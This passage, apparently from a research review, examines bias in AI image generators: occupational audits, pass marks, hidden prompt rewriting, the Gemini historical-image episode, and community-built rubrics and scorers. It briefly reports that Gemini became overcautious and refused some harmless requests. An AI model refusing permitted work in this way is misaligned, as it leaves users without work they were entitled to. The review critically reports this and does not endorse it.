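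It is debatable whether flattering some groups more than others wrongs anyone. A picture of an ordinary-looking Nigerian doctor is arguably a better portrayal than one of a German doctor who looks like a fashion model. The complaint has to be about how the groups compare. A generator that flatters everybody but flatters white people most repeats an old racial ranking, even if none of its pictures is insulting.

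### What generated faces do to real applicants

Alvero and colleagues then ran a hiring experiment in which 570 American adults rated applicants for a customer service job. Everyone saw the same twelve test candidates, with photographs of real people. They also saw eight other candidates, mixed in with the twelve, whose pictures depended on the participant's group. One group saw real faces, another saw the same faces slightly retouched, and a third saw AI-generated faces. The written qualifications were the same in each case.

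| Ratings of the same twelve real candidates | Change after seeing AI faces |
|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.15 points lower |
| Trustworthiness | 0.17 points lower |
| Chosen for an interview | 72.5%, compared with 77.4% |

Retouched faces had no such effect. The candidates with AI faces were themselves rated slightly more hireable and trustworthy than those with real faces, so participants don't seem to have simply disliked them.

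The effects are small, and the researchers made them easier to find by choosing exceptionally attractive AI faces, which averaged 5.75 in the earlier ratings, against 2.99 for the real ones. The AI faces also differed from the real faces in polish and in the mix of groups shown, and retouching barely changed how attractive the real faces were. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether beauty, some other artificial quality or something else caused the harm. The experiment covered one job and one sitting, and ordinary AI pictures might have smaller effects.

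Even so, it points to people whom neither kind of inclusion covers. The twelve candidates weren't searching, and nobody had generated pictures of them. A portrayal score would probably rate the AI faces highly, since they look competent and dignified, but it would miss the loss to the real applicants beside them.

### Targets without a pass mark

Most of this research can't be used to judge whether an image generator is fair enough to use. Smith and colleagues found that researchers usually either describe a skew or name an ideal, such as equal shares, and measure the distance from it. Few say how close is close enough. They call an ideal without a pass mark "target fairness" and one with a pass mark "threshold fairness". They think target fairness is fine for exploring a model, but that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness should set a threshold in advance and allow for chance.

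Naik and Nushi checked whether the share of women in generated images of each occupation was within five percentage points of the real share, but they did not specify how many of the 43 occupations had to meet this standard. Smith and colleagues cite the audit as an example of target fairness in one place and of threshold fairness in another.

Chance also makes the figure of eight in 43 hard to interpret. Suppose women hold half the jobs in an occupation, and a generator has a 50 per cent chance of drawing a woman in each picture. In a sample of 50 pictures, the share of women will still fall outside the five-point band about 48 per cent of the time. If women hold a tenth of the jobs, and the generator draws them at that rate, this happens about 23 per cent of the time. A perfectly proportional generator might therefore fail on about a third of the occupations. Eight out of 43 is still a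 poor result, even though a perfect score was not a realistic expectation.

A stricter rule would require the whole margin of error to lie inside the band. With 50 pictures of an evenly split occupation, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 14 points either way, so no generator could pass. With 1,000 pictures, the margin is about three points, and a generator that produced 510 pictures of women would pass.

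A pass mark lets people check a claim of fairness, but it doesn't justify the target. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely defend choosing equal shares or real-world proportions as the target, and point out that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly.

### Words the user never typed

A company can change who appears in generated pictures without retraining the model by adding words to users' prompts, and the users may never find out. For example, when users type "a doctor", a program adds "Asian woman" to some of the requests, and the generator draws whatever the longer prompt describes.

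In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had made the people in DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse, but didn't fully explain how. Some users tried prompts that ended with "a sign that says", and got pictures of signs with words such as "black" or "female" on them. Luccioni and colleagues mention the suspicion that OpenAI was adding words to prompts, and say they had no way to control for it. They also couldn't be sure they were testing the same model from one day to the next. An audit of a commercial product therefore measures the model and any hidden instructions together, and the company can change those instructions at any time. A company can also disclose how it changes prompts, as OpenAI did when it gave outside developers using DALL-E 3 through its programming interface the rewritten prompt along with the picture.

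The best-known failure of this kind of correction came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini asked for a German soldier in 1943 and got Black and Asian people in German uniforms. Requests for popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began to restore the feature that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2020 paper on inclusion, suggested to the Washington Post that Google might have been adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts.

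The images of the soldiers misrepresented both the German army and the groups shown, because they put people from groups that the Nazis despised into Nazi uniforms. This hardly includes those people, yet the images would count as an improvement if inclusion were measured by a head count with equal shares as the target.

The episode affected American policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites the popes, founding fathers and Vikings as its first example. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that are truthful when users ask for facts, including historical ones, and ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance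 issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts.

The order defines its subject as models that answer in natural language. It is unclear whether this covers a separate image generator, even though the order begins with pictures. It would count against secretly rewriting prompts for diversity, but seems to do little about unintended skew. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, which produced no one labelled Black in Balestri's 1,600 pictures, came from the same company as the generator that produced the diverse soldiers. Balestri suspects that its skew towards women is an overcorrection, but outsiders can't check this.

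### When the count improves

Even a correction that aims only to balance the numbers can fail. Nizam and Davis tested several methods for making pictures of 30 occupations show light, medium and dark skin equally often. Without any correction, fewer than 2 per cent of the people shown in high-status jobs had dark skin, compared with 48 per cent in low-status jobs. EntiGen, an earlier method that adds phrases about diversity to the prompt, moved the results further from equal shares than no correction did, raising the dark-skinned share to 78 per cent in high-status jobs and 93 per cent in low-status ones.

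Nizam and Davis think that prompts for dark skin have a strong effect, and prompts for light skin have little, because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but seldom mention light skin.

The method proposed in one study sets in advance how many pictures each group should get, then uses a separate prompt for each group. In pictures of high-status jobs, the share of dark-skinned people rose to 30 per cent, close to the target of a third. The average error, measured as the sum of the squared gaps between the actual and target share for each skin tone, fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

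But they acknowledge that they didn't test whether adding a word about ethnicity also changes the clothes, setting or expression. The earlier audits give good reason to worry that it does. Suppose a generator draws ten white doctors in a bright, modern hospital. The company starts rewriting half the prompts to say "Ethiopian doctor", and the generator puts all five of these doctors in a run-down clinic. The set now meets its target, but it also contains a stereotype that wasn't there before. Bianchi and colleagues similarly found that skin tones in DALL-E's images varied more after OpenAI added its safeguards, but other stereotypes remained.

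AlDahoul and colleagues built two fixes. To make each group appear equally often, they trained twelve versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system pick among them at random. They trained these versions on the model's own pictures, so the Middle Eastern men presumably still tended to look alike. To vary the faces within each race, they trained another version on photographs of real people, which reduced the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41. Neither fix addressed what the people were doing or where they were.

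### Letting the user choose the target

Nizam and Davis's tool lets the user set the target and records the choice, so that anyone can compare it with the pictures. This avoids much of what went wrong with Gemini. A teacher preparing a lesson on the Second World War could ask for historically accurate soldiers, and an advertiser could ask for a varied group of customers, without hidden corrections to either request. The tool also seems to fit the American order, which allows judgements the user has asked for.

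However, Nizam and Davis's tool gives the people shown no say. If a user asks for only one group in the pictures, the tool will follow that instruction. Nizam and Davis tested such extreme targets to see whether the tool would meet them, and they state that it doesn't prevent biased targets. The statistics it looks up may also be wrong, because they come from a language model.

Setting a target for skin tone also doesn't control how people are portrayed. For the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", Stable Diffusion tended to produce pictures of people with darker skin. When the target was equal shares, each of the six skin types came within two percentage points of a sixth of the pictures. That is an improvement for people whom viewers might otherwise associate with crime. But the shares would be the same even if the dark-skinned suspects scowled and the light-skinned ones looked frightened.

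Many users will also never change the setting, so the company that chooses the default mix will still decide whom most people see.

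## What do people say about pictures of their own group, and can their judgement become a measure?

Most of the crowd workers and researchers who labelled pictures for the audits had no particular connection with the people shown. A few research teams have instead asked Ugandans about pictures of Uganda, and people of short stature about pictures of people like themselves. Members of a group notice much that a head count leaves out. They also disagree with each other, which makes it hard to turn their opinions into a score.

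### Thatched huts in Kampala

For *Back to the Communities*, researchers at three British universities used Google's Gemini to generate pictures of scenes from eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They used 13 prompts for each country, on subjects such as breakfast and birthday parties, and generated three pictures per prompt. About three people from each country, including one member of the research team, judged its 39 pictures. They wrote down what they expected before seeing the pictures, rated each one, and then discussed the results.

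The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Ugandans were the most offended, calling 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning. Gemini's pictures showed a poor, rural country even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator said that a house doesn't have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025, and another feared that the pictures would put off tourists.

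The Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every picture but nothing demeaning in any. They explained that the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. A measure that only counted stereotypes would therefore rank Switzerland as the worst-treated of the eight countries, although its evaluators hardly minded. The researchers suggest that the Swiss were relaxed about the stereotypes because they felt their country had more control over its own image.

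Ratings of how a picture makes people feel can also miss objections that they raise in discussion. The Irish evaluators laughed at the amount of Guinness in their family scenes from Gemini, and gave those pictures fairly cheerful ratings. In discussion, though, they treated the drinking as a series of small insults, and those living abroad minded it more than those in Ireland.

With about three people per country, these percentages describe a few people's reactions and can't be used to estimate how often Gemini's pictures demean Ugandans in general. Gemini also sometimes changed faces and clothes slightly when the researchers downloaded a picture. But it doesn't take a large sample to establish that a picture is wrong if it shows a capital city with only huts.

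### Details that outsiders miss

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues brought together 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well through their life, work or studies. The participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran these on four image generators and showed each person the results for four or five prompts.

A prompt for Bangladeshi Language Day, which commemorates a struggle to have Bengali recognised, produced pictures with Hindi writing. The generators depicted Bangladesh's war of independence with men in turbans, who looked to one participant more like Indian soldiers. An American crowd worker counting South Asian faces would probably have found nothing wrong with either set.

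Some faults lay in what the pictures had in common. In the pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, all the men wore the traditional tunic and loose trousers, and most wore prayer caps. Each man was plausible on his own, but a participant pointed out that many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, saw two faults. Pictures of a Dalit person's daily life showed dirt and hardship but no music or dancing, and a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali produced a family celebrating as upper-caste Hindus do.

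Disabled people have reported similar faults. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) describes eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people found that image generators kept reducing each disability to a stock figure. According to a summary in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026), these figures tended to be sad, lonely and inactive, and the generators often made a wheelchair or cane more prominent than its user. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2024, and *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the results as often stereotyped and inaccurate.

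Experience also helps people judge whether the things in a picture would work. One generated picture showed a schoolgirl of short stature on a stepping stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan woman who rated it for Thieme and colleagues thought the girl looked like a young child in uniform. She also thought anyone could easily fall off the stool, because the ones she knows fold up and have a second step. Someone without her experience might have given the picture full marks because it showed a girl, a stool and a blackboard.

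People from outside a region may even prefer stereotyped pictures of it. Thieme and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Melissa Hall and others in which outsiders tended to favour exaggerated pictures and overlook realistic ones. If this is common, a company that hires the cheapest raters could make its pictures worse by following their advice.

### Disagreement within a group

Krippendorff's alpha is another scale of agreement, on which 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. In *Back to the Communities*, it averaged 0.53 over all the questions among the Pakistani evaluators, 0.01 among the South Koreans and −0.06 among the Nigerians.

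Evaluators from the same group disagreed for different reasons. Gemini showed a Swiss man in Bavarian lederhosen, and two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German speaker gave it 1. The German speaker was better informed, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer. In the Nigerian and South Korean groups, nobody had made a factual mistake. Two Nigerian men were happy with a portrait that the only woman in their group found demeaning, and she was also the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria. Among the South Koreans, only the youngest objected that Gemini kept drawing people with double eyelids, which many South Koreans consider a mark of beauty.

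Agreement was highest within the Pakistani and Irish groups of evaluators, each made up of women of about the same age. High agreement may therefore show only that the raters resemble each other. A company could get impressive agreement figures by choosing a panel of similar people, but it would then miss everyone else's objections.

Caste made a comparable difference in the South Asian study. Participants from an oppressed caste described the clichés about Dalits in depth, while other Indian participants did not. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English, and they think most probably came from cities and the upper classes. An all-Indian panel like this may not know much about Dalit life, even though it knows far more about India than Americans do. The researchers don't think dividing people into smaller groups would solve this, since even a small group has members with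 more power than others.

Some people also had doubts about being included at all. A participant from India worried that if generators learned to imitate kalamkari, a traditional textile art, mass-produced copies would crowd out the artisans. One from Pakistan wondered whether it would be better to opt out. Yet in *Back to the Communities*, a man from Myanmar said he had tried almost every generator and none had produced a recognisable picture of Rohingya people. A score for how well a picture portrays a group can capture his complaint, but not someone else's wish to keep the group out of the system.

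### Yes-or-no questions

One way to turn such opinions into a measure is to write a rubric, a list of questions that anyone can apply to a new picture. *Back to the Communities* had planned something like this but dropped it after experts at its workshops warned against a universal test of culture. One participant found the pictures "kind of off" but couldn't say why, and a reaction like that is hard to turn into a yes-or-no question.

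Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, kept the rubric but made its scope much narrower. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from the state of Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that matter to it, such as a guide cane or a racing boat. Participants looked at photographs and generated pictures, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether each was fit to represent the object to the public. Then they listed the features that mattered most.

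The researchers turned the answers into questions for judging pictures. The rubric for a guide cane has seven questions, including whether parts of the cane are white, whether it has a tip at the bottom and whether it looks different from a wooden walking stick. Participants cared about the last point because most people who use walking sticks can see. A picture counts as appropriate only if it passes every question.

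Some of the questions record a preference. A braille notetaker can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, so a picture of either is accurate, but the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard because it reflects a culture of touch and supports their campaign for public funding. The researchers could not have learned this from an encyclopedia. When they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for the same device, it got even the facts wrong, requiring a screen for visual feedback.

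Workshop participants disagreed about a third of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore left out of their rubrics any feature that people argued about, such as red reflective tape on a cane. They admit that this may favour the dominant view within a group. The rubrics matched the majority's verdict on over 80 per cent of the workshop pictures, but they came from discussions of those same pictures.

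They then generated 300 new pictures, 50 of each object, and compared a researcher's answers with GPT-4o's. The two agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of the pictures, depending on the object. But few of the pictures were appropriate, so a judge that rejected every picture without looking would also have agreed with the researcher often. The last column of the table shows how often.

| Object | Appropriate, according to the researcher | GPT-4o agrees | Rejecting everything agrees |
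|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture without looking at it. Only about a quarter of the notetaker pictures it passed were appropriate. It agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent of the time on whether braille dots formed valid letters, which they must do for blind users to read them.

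The rubrics are more useful when people apply them, because they show exactly what a generator gets wrong. But they cover only objects, so a picture of a helpless blind man being led across a road would pass if he held the right cane. Johnson and colleagues say that scoring whole scenes will take further work.

### Four hundred photographs

Thieme and colleagues started from pictures that people liked. They worked with three organisations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. (The last two organisations chose their own terms.) One person in each organisation led the project three days a week for three months.

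The leads first picked about ten photographs that represented their community well and explained why. They grouped their ideas into themes such as education, work or family, consulted other members, and then each collected a library of 400 photographs. Members donated some and posed for others. To include children without needing their guardians' permission, the American lead asked adults to donate pictures from their own childhoods.

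The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments had to settle whether its library should show blind people in the countryside. Sixteen people attended its workshop, mostly young adults with formal jobs in Nairobi, and some feared that such pictures would reinforce stereotypes. They also saw that leaving the pictures out would be unfair to rural members, none of whom attended. The lead went to meet rural members, found many blind farmers, and added farming to the library. His decision doesn't conflict with the Ugandans' complaint about Kampala, because they objected to seeing only the countryside.

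The American lead said she would feel validated if some generated pictures still showed people of average height staring at people with dwarfism, as they often do. Members of a group don't necessarily want flattering pictures, then, and some would object to pictures of the world as it ought to be.

### From ratings to a Community Scorer

The researchers use *preferred representation* to mean the way a community wishes to be portrayed. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* introduced a program designed to predict it, built from the three libraries.

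Each photograph in a library has a written description. The researchers picked 100 descriptions per community and gave them to three image generators, which produced 300 pictures. The lead rated each picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then further trained Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model that can process both pictures and text, on most of these ratings until it could predict the rest. The resulting model, called a Community Scorer, takes a new picture and its prompt and returns a number from 1 to 5.

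The leads gave one overall rating because they couldn't answer finer questions, such as whether it was worse to draw a disabled adult as a child or to leave out the disability. An overall rating also lets a good scene outweigh a small error. The lead for the vision-impaired community would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind pupil working hands-on among sighted classmates in a recognisably Kenyan school, even if the braille machine was slightly wrong. Under a rubric like Johnson's, any picture with an inaccurately drawn machine would fail. That rule is better for a catalogue of braille machines, but I'd trust the lead's rating for a poster about schools.

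To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 plain prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The researchers compared each scorer's ranking of the pictures with the lead's using Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs. If we ignore ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

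A tau of 1 means that the scorer and the lead rank every pair the same way, and guessing would give a tau of 0. A tau of 0.50 means they rank 75 pairs in 100 the same way and 25 the opposite way (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50). A tau of 0.22 means they rank 61 in 100 the same way.

| Measure | What it estimates | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | the lead's rating | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
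| LLaVAScore | match with the prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE | cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HPSv2 | what people in general like | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | match with the prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| VQ2 | answers to questions about the picture | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without the extra training | the lead's rating | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the standard measures barely predict the leads' preferences. Choosing pictures by CLIPScore would match the preferences of the Kenyan lead for people of short stature about as often as choosing at random. The last row shows that Phi-4 could not predict the leads' preferences before it was trained on their ratings. The improvement from training is statistically significant for all three communities.

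The lead over LLaVAScore, the strongest of the standard measures overall, is less certain. The probabilities of seeing such differences by chance were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and none was below the researchers' threshold of about 0.017 (0.05 ÷ 3, because they made three comparisons). They attribute this to the small number of pictures, which is plausible because all three differences are in the same direction. For the vision-impaired community, however, CAIRE came within 0.05 of the scorer, and I'm not confident that difference would hold in a larger test.

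The researchers also tried the scorers as filters, discarding every picture that scored below 4. The untrained model kept 95 to 100 per cent of the pictures whatever their quality. The Community Scorers kept 69 to 90 per cent of the pictures the lead had rated 4 or 5, but only 20 to 50 per cent of those the lead had rated 1 or 2.

How much this helps depends on where a filter falls in those ranges. If half of a generator's pictures are bad, a filter with the best figure in each range leaves a set in which 18 per cent are bad. With the worst figure in each, 42 per cent are bad, and most users would barely notice the improvement from 50.

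### One lead for thousands of members

The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments reaches more than 3,000 learners, but only one person, the lead, rated its pictures. The researchers defend this by saying he had earned the authority to speak for the community. After the workshop with sixteen people, he travelled to schools and colleges in cities and villages and consulted more than fifty members as they made and reviewed photographs. By the end, he could easily explain the community's priorities.

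This is a good argument for letting him choose the themes, but a weaker one for letting him rate all 300 pictures. The members he consulted had discussed photographs and never saw how he applied their views to the generated pictures. Because he was the only rater, there are also no differences of opinion to publish, so nobody can tell which of his ratings other members would dispute. The consultation on short stature also included no older people, and the American organisation's consultation did not include its LGBTQ members.

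When the lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, he also disagreed with some of his own earlier ratings. The two sets agreed at 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large differences count for more than small ones. Most of the changes were by one point. From examples, the researchers concluded that he had become more observant, since he often lowered a rating after spotting something he had missed, such as a blindfold on a blind person.

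That is reassuring about the lead but less so about the scorer, which learned from the ratings he made before his judgement improved. The scorer's agreement with him is only 0.24 on the same scale, so his inconsistency can't be the only reason it is low. The researchers had repeat ratings for only this community.

As a fairly easy check, ten other members could rate fifty of the same pictures. If their ratings matched the lead's about as closely as his own repeat ratings match each other, one rater would be enough. If rural members consistently rated the farming pictures higher than he did, the organisation would know it needed a second opinion on those pictures.

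### An easy test

The scorers' test was fairly easy. The prompts were new, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects that overlapped with the libraries, and the pictures came from the same three generators as the training pictures. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether a scorer measures what a community cares about, not how it handles unfamiliar subjects. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a company would still need to know how well the scorers work on pictures of an unfamiliar subject, such as a blind astronaut, made by a newer generator.

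To spare the leads, the researchers also removed the most offensive pictures beforehand, including blind people in blindfolds and people with dwarfism drawn as elves, although they evidently missed a few. I think they were right to do this, but it means nobody has shown that the scorers can recognise the worst pictures, which are the ones a filter most needs to catch. The researchers say that the scorers are not validated for extreme harms.

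The researchers deliberately gave each community its own scorer, because a single model for everybody would blur the differences between communities. The main obstacle to covering more communities is labour. Training took only two to three and a half hours on one chip, but each lead worked roughly 40 days over three months. At that rate, a company that wanted to cover a thousand communities would have to pay for 40,000 days of work. Collecting fewer ratings might save money, but the scorers improved steadily with more ratings and levelled off only at around 300.

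Having many scorers also means the company must choose between them. If someone types "a person with dwarfism" and names no country, it could use the Kenyan scorer or the American one. The two organisations rated pictures from the same 40 test prompts, so the researchers could check how often their ratings differ. When they differ, showing only pictures acceptable to both seems safer than averaging the scores, which could let through a picture that one organisation detests.

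The scorers also judge one picture at a time and ignore diversity, as the researchers acknowledge. If the scorer for vision impairment gave its highest scores to students with braille machines, a filter could return ten such students when asked for ten blind Kenyans. Each picture would deserve its score of 5, but the set would again leave out the farmers whom the lead went out of his way to include. The library sorts its photographs into themes, so an evaluator could count how many of those themes appear in a set of generated pictures and report that number beside the average score.

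### How close this comes to a portrayal score

To measure inclusion for the people shown, someone has to judge each picture on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting 3 from a lead's rating and dividing by 2 converts it to this scale, so that a 1 becomes −1, a 3 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1. The conversion assumes that the step from "very bad" to "bad" is as large as the step from "good" to "very good". The leads never said it was, but most rating scales have this weakness. With that caveat, the three organisations have produced the kind of judgement that the 2020 measure lacked.

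The leads' ratings also depend on how well a picture matches the prompt and how well it is drawn. According to Thieme and colleagues, the leads gave lower ratings to pictures that didn't match the prompt, for example when nothing showed that a woman was a teacher. They also found it hard to judge portrayal separately when a picture was badly drawn. Leaving out signs that the woman is a teacher is a problem for the searcher, but it doesn't harm her or other people of short stature. Evaluators could reduce the confusion by first removing pictures that don't match the prompt or have obvious technical faults, and asking the lead to rate only the rest.

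The leads' own ratings are much better evidence than the scorers' predictions. A scorer that puts 61 to 75 of every 100 pairs in the right order shouldn't be used to judge any single picture. It might be good enough to compare two generators over thousands of pictures, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if a scorer systematically overrated the glossy style of one generator, more pictures would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A lead could guard against this by rating a small sample from each generator.

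The method also depends on knowing which group a picture is supposed to show, which is easy when the prompt says "a blind professor". The method doesn't help with a search for "professor", where the problem may be that no blind person ever appears, or with a man in the background whose group nobody has named.

Finally, the scorers were trained only on generated pictures, so it is unclear how they would rate photographs in a stock library or in search results. A first test could use the 400 photographs that members of each community have already chosen as good portrayals. If a scorer has captured what they liked about those photographs, it should give nearly every one a 4 or a 5.
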